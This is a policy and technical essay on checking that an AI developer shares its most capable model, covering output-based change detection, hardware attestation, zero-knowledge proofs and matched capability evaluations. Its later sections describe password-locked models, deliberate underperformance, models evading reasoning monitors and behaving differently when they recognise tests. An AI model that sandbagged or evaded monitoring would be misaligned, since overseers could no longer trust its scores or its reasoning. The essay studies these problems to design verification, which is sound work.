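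Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities. Their paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore presents a method that detects changes to a model from its text output alone. At temperature zero, a model always picks its most probable next token. For some prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied and numerical noise decides between them, so the API sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, after which the API returns only one of them. To find such prompts, the tester sends random inputs three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. Finding them took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the production APIs the researchers tested.

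This kind of monitoring would be useful even if nobody cheats. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers and went undetected for weeks. At the peak, they affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests.

A baseline shows only what the API served on the day monitoring began. The monitor would probably detect a switch from the developer's best model to a cheaper one after the first week, but it would detect no change if the developer had served the cheaper one from the first day. An assessor with the declared weights therefore needs to check the endpoint at the start, and can rely on cheap monitoring after that. The monitor can't distinguish a new model from new chips or software, so the developer should log every change. The assessor can then investigate any alarm that doesn't match an entry in the log.

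If the developer must update the shared model every month, the absence of a change is also informative. If the register shows that staff moved to a better checkpoint on 3 March and the public endpoint still behaves exactly as before on 10 April, outsiders are probably still using the old model. An outsider could check this for a few cents without seeing the weights. The assessor would still need to check each new model against its declared weights, since the endpoint might have changed to a weaker model than the one listed in the register.

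### Switching models during the test

All these methods fail if the provider recognises the tester and serves the genuine model only during the test. *Trust from afar* examines this problem with variants of GPT-2, a small, old language model. The choice of test prompts mattered more than how the model had been altered. One cheating system passed a test made of repeated tokens, but a single round of mixed prompts exposed it. The paper still concludes that no statistical test alone can rule out a provider that switches models during an audit.

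Testers can make switching much harder by checking answers to requests that were never meant as a test. Rivals would use the shared model every day, and the rank test and *API-TAIL* need only one answer to each ordinary prompt. A rival could give an assessor a random sample of last month's requests and answers, and the assessor could score them against the declared weights. The developer could not have known in advance which answers the assessor would check. It could still replace a small share of the answers, or use a substitute so similar that the scores barely change. To deal with those cases, *Trust from afar* proposes attaching a cryptographic proof to each answer, tying the answer to a particular set of weights.

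## Proving which weights are running

Outside tests infer a model's identity from its answers. A developer could also attach evidence of which weights produced each answer, such as a report that the chip signs or a mathematical proof that doesn't require trusting the chip. Both identify the weights by their hash, the short code in the developer's register.

### Hashes and commitments

The hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, called the file's hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. No one has published a way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a developer that has registered a hash can't later produce other weights that match it.

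Registering a hash of the weights commits the developer to them without revealing them. Cryptographers call such a hash a commitment. The developer can open the commitment later by showing the weights to an assessor, who recomputes the hash. A short text such as a hidden system prompt needs extra protection, because an outsider could guess it and check the guess against the hash. The developer prevents this by adding a long random number to the text before hashing it.

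An assessor may need to check only a small part of a huge file. To allow this, the developer cuts the file into pieces, hashes each piece, then hashes the hashes in pairs until only one is left. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root. To prove that one piece out of a million belongs to the file, the developer reveals that piece and 20 hashes from the tree, because $2^{20}$ is just over a million. The 20 hashes total 640 bytes.

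A hash identifies a file but doesn't show which model it contains. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) points out that a commitment binds particular weights, not a marketing name. If the developer fills in the register itself, someone else has to confirm that the hash listed for K7 belongs to the model that staff know as K7.

### A signed report from the chip

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including the owner's operating system. On current AI servers, the main processor runs the serving software in encrypted memory, and Nvidia's Confidential Computing mode extends the protection to the AI chips and the links between them (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*). The operator can run the model but can't read or alter it.

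The hardware can also produce a signed statement of what it loaded, which is called attestation. For a shared model, it would work like this:

1. As the machine starts, the hardware hashes each piece of software before running it and stores the hashes where later software can't change them.
2. The serving software loads the weights, hashes them and adds the result to the report. It has to do this itself because the start-up measurement normally covers only software.
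3. The processor signs the report with a secret key that its manufacturer put there. The report includes a random number that the verifier has just sent, so the developer can't reuse an old one. The AI chip signs a report of its own, and *C8s* (2026) describes a system that combines the two.
4. The verifier checks that the signatures trace back to the manufacturers. For an Nvidia chip, as *EnclaveX* (2026) explains, this includes asking Nvidia whether it has revoked any certificates and comparing the chip's driver and firmware with Nvidia's reference values. The verifier then compares the hash of the weights with the register.

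The verifier also has to know what the serving software does. The software could be written to hash K7 but answer with K6, and its report would still look correct. Cai and colleagues therefore call for open-source serving software and a way to publish or verify model hashes. If the developer wants to keep its software secret, an assessor could read the code on the developer's premises and record its hash.

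Attestation can run with little loss of speed. Cai and colleagues measured a 3% loss of throughput on an Nvidia H100 chip running a small Llama model with 64 simultaneous requests, and a 15% loss with only one. Asad and Grunseid found losses of about 1–3% on the newer B200 when the software was well configured, though losses with standard software could be 30–40%. Training on eight chips was 10–13% slower. They did not test whether the protection holds against an attacker.

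### Whom the verifier has to trust

Attestation requires the verifier to trust the chipmakers instead of the developer. The verifier must also trust that nobody has extracted a signing key, and current hardware protects these keys poorly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, says manufacturers gave up resistance to physical attacks so that they could protect terabytes of memory at low cost. Identical data in memory produces identical encrypted data, and an attack called TEE.fail exploits this with a device placed on the connection between processor and memory. *πCreds* (2026) says that extracting the signing key this way is practical and completely invalidates attestation. With one stolen key, a developer could sign a report for any weights until the manufacturer revoked the key.

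Nvidia lists sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope for the H100, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. This is acceptable for an ordinary customer who rents chips from a cloud company, because the company guards the building and has little reason to attack its own machines. Under a sharing duty, the developer is the party under suspicion and may own the building, so the verifier would also need seals, cameras or inspectors around the machines.

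The problem is worse between states because China would have to trust American chip makers, and the Chinese and American governments could each afford an expensive laboratory attack. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state, though they think physical inspections can often make up for missing technology. Baker and colleagues add that states may have to replace insecure chips.

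*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can inspect everything going in and out. Opening the enclosure would erase the signing key. The design would be open source, so rival states could examine it. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but several technical problems remain and early versions might have to compromise on security.

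Attestation also depends on the type of chip. According to noze, Google has described protected environments for its own AI chips, but it checks those machines against its internal reference values. Those checks would give little assurance to a verifier that distrusted Google.

### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that the weights with a given hash turn a given prompt into a given answer, without revealing the weights. The developer's software translates every step of the calculation into equations and compresses them into a short proof, which the verifier checks using the hash, the prompt and the answer. If any equation is false, the proof almost certainly fails. *NanoZK* (2026) makes a separate proof for each layer of the model and links the proofs with hashes. For small models, each proof is about 6.9 KB.

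Producing the proof takes far longer than running the model. Among the earlier systems that *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reviews, zkLLM needed 803 seconds for Llama-2-13B on a single chip. The newer FlashProve handled a model with 400 billion weights, but its proving time per chip was about 72 times what an ordinary deployment needs to process the prompt. According to noze, the start-up Attestable reports 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100 but hasn't published the total proving time or named its proof system.

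A developer can save time by proving only a random part of the calculation. Lim and Yong split the calculation into chunks and have the developer commit to the values passing between them before it learns which chunks it must prove. For Llama-2-70B, the developer proved the first and last chunks and a random three of the 161 between them. Almost any chunk would expose a developer that had used different weights throughout, but if only one interior chunk were false, the chance of catching it would be 3 in 161, or 1.9%. The verifier must choose the random chunks after the developer commits. Otherwise the developer could keep trying until the sample missed the false chunk, and with GPT-2 each attempt took only 12.5 milliseconds.

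*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli et al., 2026) replaces the proof with spot checks. The developer commits to every internal value in a Merkle tree, and the verifier follows a random path from the answer back to the prompt, recalculating one value in each layer. This takes milliseconds instead of minutes but reveals some of the weights. The method is designed to catch models that behave very differently from the declared one, so it might miss a switch to the previous checkpoint.

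The simplest method is to rerun some of the prompts and compare the answers. The developer logs each prompt, answer and setting, along with the random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. An assessor loads the registered weights on a separate machine and reruns a random sample. If 1% of the answers came from another model, and rerunning a prompt always revealed such an answer, 300 reruns would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

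Researchers have made this check more sensitive and reduced the computation it needs. Song describes TOPLOC, which adds a 258-byte record of internal values for every 32 tokens and lets the assessor check them in a single pass over the text. DiFR uses the shared seed and can tell a 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly. The assessor has to see the weights and the prompts, so the check must run on a machine that both sides trust. A regulator could arrange that inside the developer's data centre. Scher and Thiergart say it would be difficult between states, where a proof that reveals neither the weights nor the prompts would be worth the computation it requires.

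### Why honest runs differ

The rounding that makes log probabilities fluctuate also makes a repeated answer hard to judge. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it rounds the sum to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A large model does billions of such additions, and their order varies from run to run.

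A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, after which the answers diverge. Cai and colleagues set two models to always pick the most probable token, then sent 100 prompts to several API services and to their own copies of the models. The outputs never matched exactly.

Zero-knowledge systems usually avoid rounding by converting the model to whole-number arithmetic. The proof then covers the converted copy rather than the model that produced the answer. In Lim and Yong's tests, the converted model chose the same next token as the original about 85% of the time. If agreement on each token were independent, the two would agree on 20 tokens in a row about 4% of the time.

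Song's FlashProve-Next, from November 2026, works with the model as it normally runs. The developer first publishes a commitment to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and rule for picking tokens. The server records intermediate values while it answers, and a background program later proves randomly chosen parts of the record. Each check starts from the values the server recorded, so rounding errors don't build up from layer to layer. None of 392,928 honest calculations on two small models exceeded the permitted error when the settings were suitable. Under a default setting in PyTorch, a widely used AI program, 2,268 of 3,024 results in one group exceeded it, so an honest developer would have to correct its settings before committing to them.

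The permitted error also allows some cheating. With 32,000 tokens of text, a developer could in theory skip about a third of the computation by ignoring the earlier text that matters least. The default thresholds are looser still, and a developer could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Song chose these thresholds to catch cruder cheating, such as sending a whole request to another model. Limiting replacements to 10% of tokens would take about 6.6 times as much proving work.

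These are the measured costs of one proof:

| System and model | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestable, Gemma 4 31B | Not published | 4.35–7.92 MiB | 0.16–0.65 seconds | Weights |
| Lim and Yong, Llama-2-70B | 1,259 seconds | 4.34 MiB | 46.3 seconds | No guarantee |
| Song, Qwen3-0.6B | 450 seconds | 8 MiB | 10.8 seconds | Weights, hidden prompts and hidden reasoning |

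Song's model is tiny by current standards, yet the whole process took about 103 times as long as producing the answer. Song suggests proving a random 1% of answers, but even that would roughly double computing costs. For now, a regulator with access to the developer's premises would do better to repeat a sample of answers.

### Tracing a hash to a training run

These methods show that the registered weights produced an answer, but the developer may have registered the wrong weights. It could use $5.5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP to train K7, register a much smaller model's hash as K7, and keep the real K7 to itself. To detect this, an assessor has to connect the registered hash to the training run.

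The developer could store checkpoints throughout training and commit to their hashes, the training data and the order in which it used them. The assessor would load one checkpoint, repeat the 100 training steps that led to the next one and check that the resulting weights match its hash. If 5% of these 100-step segments were false, 60 random checks would find at least one with 95% probability. But a developer that swapped in other weights at a single point would falsify only one segment. If there were 1,000 segments, 60 checks would find it 6% of the time. The assessor should therefore also look for a sudden jump in the weights between neighbouring checkpoints.

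Rounding is a bigger obstacle here, because even the smallest rounding difference changes the whole hash. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, estimate that making training exactly repeatable would add 1.6–8.2% to its cost. In their plan, the developer would repeat the chosen steps itself and prove in zero knowledge that the results match its commitments. Devices on the network cables would record hashes of the traffic between servers, because a developer could otherwise commit to a consistent record of a run that never took place.

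Nobody has built the full system, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept to take about three years. They cite an earlier estimate by Baker and colleagues that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000, and argue that checking only selected steps avoids most of that increase. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a separate scheme for proving training, covers models of up to 13 billion weights, but it calculates proving times by adding up measurements of individual operations.

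The plan by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, so it could trace a model to its pretraining run but not through the post-training that produces much of its ability. The assessor also can't repeat a run that the developer never committed to.

### An illustration: a receipt for every answer

In a hypothetical scheme that uses attestation to support a sharing duty, every answer comes with a receipt, whether it goes to staff or to an outsider. The receipt contains the hash of the weights, the hash of the serving software, the time and a serial number. The serving software signs it with a key created inside the TEE, and the chip's report certifies the key. The developer's own signature would not be enough because, as Song points out, it would be a statement by the party under suspicion.

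Each week the verifier collects the receipts, without the prompts or answers, and lists the hashes:

| Hash of the weights | Answers to staff | Answers to outsiders | Register entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| a41f… | 9,400,000 | 61,000,000 | K7, checkpoint 3 |
| 9c07… | 310,000 | 0 | K7, fine-tuned on the firm's own code |
| e5d2… | 42,000 | 0 | None |
| 7b30… | 0 | 25,000,000 | K6 |

If $I$ is the set of hashes that staff used and $E$ the set available to outsiders, the rule is

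$$I \subseteq E.$$

9c07… and e5d2… break the rule, and the developer has to explain both. The missing register entry for e5d2… is the more serious problem. K6 doesn't break the rule, because the developer may offer outsiders extra models. Serial numbers on the receipts would reveal deletions, though only the verifier should see the numbers. Song avoids such counters because customers could use them to work out how many requests others send.

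The rule would raise many alarms even at an honest firm, because fine-tuning a model changes its hash, and so does storing the same weights at lower precision. If 40 teams each fine-tuned a model once a week, the verifier would see 2,080 new hashes a year, most of them from models no better than the shared one for general work. But the rule can't exempt all fine-tuned versions, since post-training accounts for much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3. An unmatched hash is best treated as a reason to test that model. The receipt would also have to cover any small add-on files, because a developer can use them to change a model's behaviour without changing the main weights.

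A machine outside the scheme issues no receipts, and a hidden model doesn't need many machines. The largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, takes up about 810 GB, and a B200 chip has 183 GB of usable memory. Five chips could hold the model, so a single eight-chip server could run it for a small group of researchers. The verifier would have to account for all of the firm's computing power to know that no such server existed.

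Staff can have better access than outsiders even when the hashes match. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 would produce the same hash despite Fable's filters, and the hash would also stay the same if staff had better tools or more inference compute. A receipt could record some of these settings. FlashProve-Next already commits the developer to its hidden prompts and reasoning settings, but it doesn't protect against a model that cuts its own reasoning short.

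Even if every machine issued receipts and every hash matched, the verifier would know only that outsiders could use the same weights as staff. The developer might still have a better checkpoint in storage that nobody had run. A hash also contains no information about ability, so a valid proof for a poor model looks just like one for a good model. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues run benchmarks inside a TEE so that users can confirm they are getting the model that an auditor tested. This ties a score to a particular set of weights, but the verifier still has to test two attested models to find out which is better.

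## Running the same tests on internal and shared models

In a matched evaluation, a verifier gives two registered models the same tasks under the same conditions. This can show whether one of a firm's many internal fine-tuned models is better than the shared model or only has a different hash.

AI developers already make similar comparisons when testing for safety. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum on how developers test for dangerous abilities, describes comparing a new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model scores lower, the developer can skip more expensive tests. A developer required to share its most capable model would also gain from a low score for its newest one, so a verifier needs the same precautions against underestimating the model, plus additional ones.

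### Designing a fair comparison

The verifier should write the tasks and keep them secret until the test. A developer that knew them in advance could train the shared model on the answers, which would close the gap between the models on those tasks only. The weights of an internal model can't leave the firm, so the tasks have to run on the developer's premises. Unless the test ran inside a trusted execution environment, the verifier should assume afterward that the developer has a copy of the tasks. The verifier should therefore use each set of tasks for only one test and run it on both models on the same day.

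The tasks also have to be hard enough. If the shared model solves 97% of them, no internal model can lead by more than 3 percentage points. Anthropic ran into this problem when it assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. Most of its tests of autonomous work were saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. A survey that small can't measure a lead of a few points.

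Both models need the same tools and surrounding software. Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of the AI company Hugging Face, has pointed out that a weaker model could outperform a stronger one if it had better surrounding software (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). But identical tools can also be unfair if the firm built them for the shared model and the internal one works best with others. The verifier should therefore run the comparison twice, once with a standard set of tools and once with the best set available for each model.

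Both models should also get the same inference budget, such as the 2 million tokens per task in the sample register entry. Some models outperform others only when they can reason for a long time, so part of the test is worth repeating at a tenth of the budget and at several times the budget. If the internal model's lead grows with the budget, testing only at the lowest setting would understate how useful it is to the firm's researchers.

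Graders should receive the answers without the models' names. Human graders might still recognise a model by its style, so programs are better graders where a task has a checkable result, such as code that passes hidden tests. Refusals should be counted separately. The Frontier Model Forum recommends checking whether a low score reflects a lack of ability or a refusal to answer. If an internal model refuses 30 tasks it could have solved out of 500, its score understates its ability by 6 percentage points. Testing versions without safeguards, like the "helpful-only" version of Claude Mythos Preview, avoids this problem.

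These tests compare the models themselves. To compare the access outsiders get, the verifier would test the shared model again through an ordinary customer's account, with its usual filters and limits. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 would score the same in the first comparison but differ widely on cybersecurity tasks in the second.

### How many tasks it takes

Suppose both models attempt 500 tasks, with these results:

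| | Shared model solves it | Shared model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Internal model solves it | 260 | 60 |
| Internal model fails | 40 | 140 |

The internal model solves 320 tasks, or 64%, and the shared model solves 300, or 60%. The 400 tasks on which they agree don't affect the gap of 4 points, which comes entirely from the 60 tasks that only the internal model solved and the 40 that only the shared model solved. With $b = 60$, $c = 40$ and $n = 500$, the gap and its standard error are

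$$\frac{b-c}{n} = 4\%, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} \approx 2\%.$$

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the true gap could be anywhere from roughly 0 to 8 points. This evidence is weak. If the models were equally good, each of the 100 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and 100 tosses give 60 or more heads about 3% of the time.

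Using the same tasks for both models makes the test much more precise. If each model had attempted its own random set of 500 tasks, the standard error would have been about 3.1 points, because one set might have been easier than the other. The verifier would have needed about 1,200 tasks per model to match the paired test's precision.

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving the gap that a test can detect takes about four times as many tasks. If the models disagree on 20% of tasks, as they do here, the number needed to detect a gap $g$ with 80% probability is roughly

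$$n \approx \frac{2.8^2 \times 0.2}{g^2}.$$

The factor 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 standard errors, for the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84, for the 80% probability.

| True gap | Tasks for a 50% chance of detecting it | Tasks for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 120 | 250 |
| 4 points | 480 | 980 |
| 2 points | 1,900 | 3,900 |
| 1 point | 7,700 | 15,700 |

With 500 tasks, a verifier would miss a real 4-point lead about half the time. If a developer passes whenever the test finds no significant gap, it benefits from a short, noisy test. The rule should instead put the burden of proof on the developer by requiring the whole confidence interval for the gap to lie below the permitted margin. With a 3-point margin, a developer whose two models were equally good would need about 1,700 tasks for an 80% chance of passing, so it would want a long test.

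Running each task several times adds some precision and takes less work than adding tasks. Because answers are partly random, even two copies of the same model will disagree on some tasks. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on 200 of the 500 tasks and always gives the same result on the others. Two runs would then disagree on about 100 tasks, as many as in the example. If the verifier runs every task five times and averages the results, the standard error from this randomness falls from 2 points to 0.9. If the models disagree because they are good at different things, repeats don't help, and only more tasks can show which strength is more common. To tell which cause applies, the verifier can first run the shared model twice on the same tasks and compare the results.

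The computing cost is manageable. If two models each attempt 500 tasks five times, using up to 2 million tokens per attempt, the total is at most 10 billion tokens, or $400,000 at Fable 5.2's list price for output. Writing the tasks is harder. A rule with monthly updates and 1,000 new tasks in each of three fields would use up 36,000 tasks a year for a single developer. The verifier could reuse a set with another developer, as long as the two developers didn't share the tasks with each other.

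Testing many models makes false alarms more likely. With ten internal models and three fields, there are 30 comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If they were independent, an honest developer would face at least one false alarm 79% of the time. Retesting each flagged model on new tasks, and acting only if it beats the shared model again, cuts that to about 7%.

### Who could run it

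The developer has the machines and expertise to run the whole test itself while the verifier watches. But someone else should choose the tasks and some of the methods, because the developer benefits from one particular result.

A rival developer would be good at running these tests and well motivated to find any lead the internal model has over the shared one. OpenAI and Anthropic have already tested each other's models, VentureBeat reported, but they were studying how the models behave in high-stakes situations, and neither had to show the other a secret model. A rival that tested an internal model would learn a lot about it, even if the two models tied. It might also exaggerate a small lead to gain access sooner.

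Government testers and independent assessors have less of a stake in the result than the developer does. OpenAI has given outside evaluators early checkpoints before release since GPT-4, but such tests have often been rushed. METR had less time with o3 and o4-mini than with earlier models, and expected that more elicitation would have produced higher scores (TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*). OpenAI was also about to release both models. Checking a sharing duty means testing models that the firm may have no plans to release, which requires assessors who already work inside the firm.

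### Embedded assessors

Both Anthropic and OpenAI admitted such assessors in the autumn of 2026. These assessors work on safety, and none is responsible for checking whether a shared model is the developer's most capable. Still, the terms of their access show what two leading developers will currently accept.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR "employee-like access". Six METR employees have Anthropic equipment and desks, and their access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and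 details of model architecture. METR may state publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, but Anthropic decides what falls into each category, as EconoTimes notes.

These terms are a clear improvement on earlier ones. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed any passage, though it removed nothing.

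OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The programme involves four organisations with separate assignments. OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects most of the terms. Two of the assessors have published their own accounts, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

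| Assessor and firm | Assignment | Models covered | Particular limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices | Access similar to that of Anthropic's risk teams | Anthropic decides what fits the redaction categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, six people for four months | Whether models work covertly against their developer | Selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints | What employees say needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof before publication |
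| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during training | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one run in its first phase |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | "A handful", including at least one internal-only model | No published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

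None of these arrangements guarantees access to every internal model. OpenAI's terms cover only a selection or a single run. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. METR's access at Anthropic is much broader and might extend to every model that the risk teams know about, but a developer that wanted to hide a model could keep it from those teams too.

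The ban on publishing results about internal-only models would prevent a verifier from publishing the full results of a matched evaluation, since half the data would come from such a model. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and a verifier could similarly report scores to a regulator in confidence. The public would only need to know whether the gap was within the margin.

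OpenAI also restricts assessors' conversations with staff. Apollo Research may talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. This is a serious loss for a matched evaluation because employees know which model they choose for difficult work and which settings make it perform well. An assessor who can't ask them may test the wrong model or use poor settings. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

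METR's work at Anthropic shows that an embedded team can learn a lot, though little of it may reach anyone else. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A verifier would need similar information, but it would set its own tasks, whereas METR analysed benchmark data that Anthropic already had.

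For this study, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. When the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic refused to supply the full report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, conceded in the reply that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

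Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" while the science of AI risk has no settled methods and outsiders must rely on opaque judgement. This objection applies less to a matched evaluation, because counting solved tasks is a more settled method than estimating the risk of losing control of AI. But a rival state that can see neither the tasks nor the scores would still have to trust the assessor's result.

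Slow publication would also weaken the check. On 5 November, METR published a review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report, which covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR disagreed with the company on one point, finding it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. The disagreement is a good sign of independence, but the review appeared 113 days after 15 July. If developers' internal lead is about two months, a comparison that takes that long would reveal a breach only after outsiders had missed most of the benefit of the model.

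### Why honest public scores prove little

If developers reported their scores honestly, a verifier could skip much of this work. There is some evidence that they do for released models. Epoch AI compared developers' announced scores with its own for eight models released between 2023 and 2025, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the scores were for GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. For GPT-5, for example, OpenAI reported 85.7% and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. None of the eight differences was statistically significant.

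Epoch AI's standard errors were between 2 and 3.2 points, so for a single model the test could detect only an exaggeration of at least about 4 to 6 points. Developers reported seven of the eight scores (Epoch AI used a third party's figure for the Mistral model), and six of those seven were higher than Epoch AI's. The average difference across the seven was 1.1 points, about the same as its standard error. This is consistent with both honest reporting and a slight tendency to choose the more flattering run.

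The bigger difficulty is that companies have the opposite incentive when they test internal models. A company announcing a new product wants a high score, and anyone with an account can catch it exaggerating. If the company had to share its most capable model, it would want a low score for any model it kept to itself, and no outsider could rerun the test. Epoch AI looked for exaggeration and found little, but nobody has done a comparable study of whether firms understate the abilities of models they haven't released.

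### Testing one model harder than the other

A developer can understate a model's score without falsifying it, by making less effort to get good results from that model. Suppose that with careful elicitation the internal model would solve 70% of the tasks and the shared model 64%. The developer spends a month improving the shared model's prompts and tools but runs the internal model with default settings, which lowers its score by 8 points. The shared model then appears better, by 64% to 62%, even though the developer reports both scores accurately.

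The verifier should therefore do its own elicitation. The developer has a reason to get the most out of the shared model, and the verifier has a reason to get the most out of the internal one. Each side can try any prompts, tools and settings on practice tasks. Both models are then tested on the secret tasks with every method that either side found useful for either model. Nobody should use the secret tasks to pick the best method, because the highest of twenty noisy scores will look good by luck alone.

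The verifier can check the result against which model the firm's employees use in their daily work. If 140 employees use K7 for programming even though K6 is just as easy to reach and cheaper to run, but the test finds no difference between them, the test has probably missed something. The verifier could then rerun the test with those employees' settings.

A dishonest developer could also train a model to perform badly unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. Ordinary prompting would be unlikely to find the phrase, but further fine-tuning can often restore the model's performance without it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to imitate a much weaker one whenever a password was missing. Fine-tuning these models on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover the hidden ability completely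 without the password. Sometimes it also restored abilities locked with different passwords.

In a matched evaluation, the verifier would fine-tune both models on the same small set of worked examples. If the shared model's score rose by 2 points and the internal model's by 15, the internal model could probably already do the tasks, because a few examples can't teach a model much. The method is less reliable without good examples, which become harder to write as models become more capable than the people writing them. A developer would most like to keep to itself a model that is better at AI research than any available expert, and the verifier might have no examples that match such a model's full ability.

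### Models that hold back unasked

A model may also do worse than it can without anyone at the firm intending it. For example, its score might depend on the purpose stated in the prompt. Suppose an internal model completes 16% of a set of difficult coding tasks when the prompt describes them as routine engineering, but only 10% when it describes them as a safety audit.

That 6-point drop would be larger than the 4-point lead in the example above. If the shared model scored the same under both framings, a test framed as a safety audit would understate the internal model's lead. Testing both models under the same conditions wouldn't remove this error, because the prompt would change only the internal model's behaviour.

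The verifier can check whether a model's score depends on the stated purpose of a task by giving it the same tasks with different, randomly chosen purposes, such as a safety audit, a customer's order or routine engineering. If the score does depend on the purpose, the verifier should use the highest score. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the success rate from 16% to 10%, the verifier would need roughly 500 tasks for each purpose, assuming that success under one purpose doesn't predict success under another. Detecting a smaller drop would take many more tasks.

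Reading a model's written reasoning might reveal that it is holding back, but this check has become less dependable. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning substantially harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. When researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring in tests, it sometimes underperformed on purpose without being detected. The tests were artificial, so they don't show how often this happens in normal use.

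Some models also recognise that they are being tested, and may behave differently as a result. Astra mentioned being tested in its reasoning much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, according to the AI news site Transformer, and Apollo Research concluded that its own tests of Astra were less informative for that reason. Astra may recognise tests even more often than its reasoning shows, because it writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models. Apollo Research was testing for misbehaviour, where a model that recognises the test may behave unusually well, but in a test of ability it may perform unusually badly. If newer models recognise tests more often, this would mostly lower the scores of internal models, which are usually newer.

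Realistic tasks would reduce the problem. The verifier could take jobs that the developer's staff finished last week, such as fixing a particular bug, and give them to both models in the environment where staff normally work. The developer knows these tasks, but it couldn't have trained either model on them if it froze the weights before staff did the work. The requests would look like any others, and the verifier could mix them with real ones over several days. This requires much deeper access than OpenAI's assessors have. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar case for safety tests. It lists models' awareness of evaluation among the reasons why outsiders should be able to test more than the final checkpoint before release.

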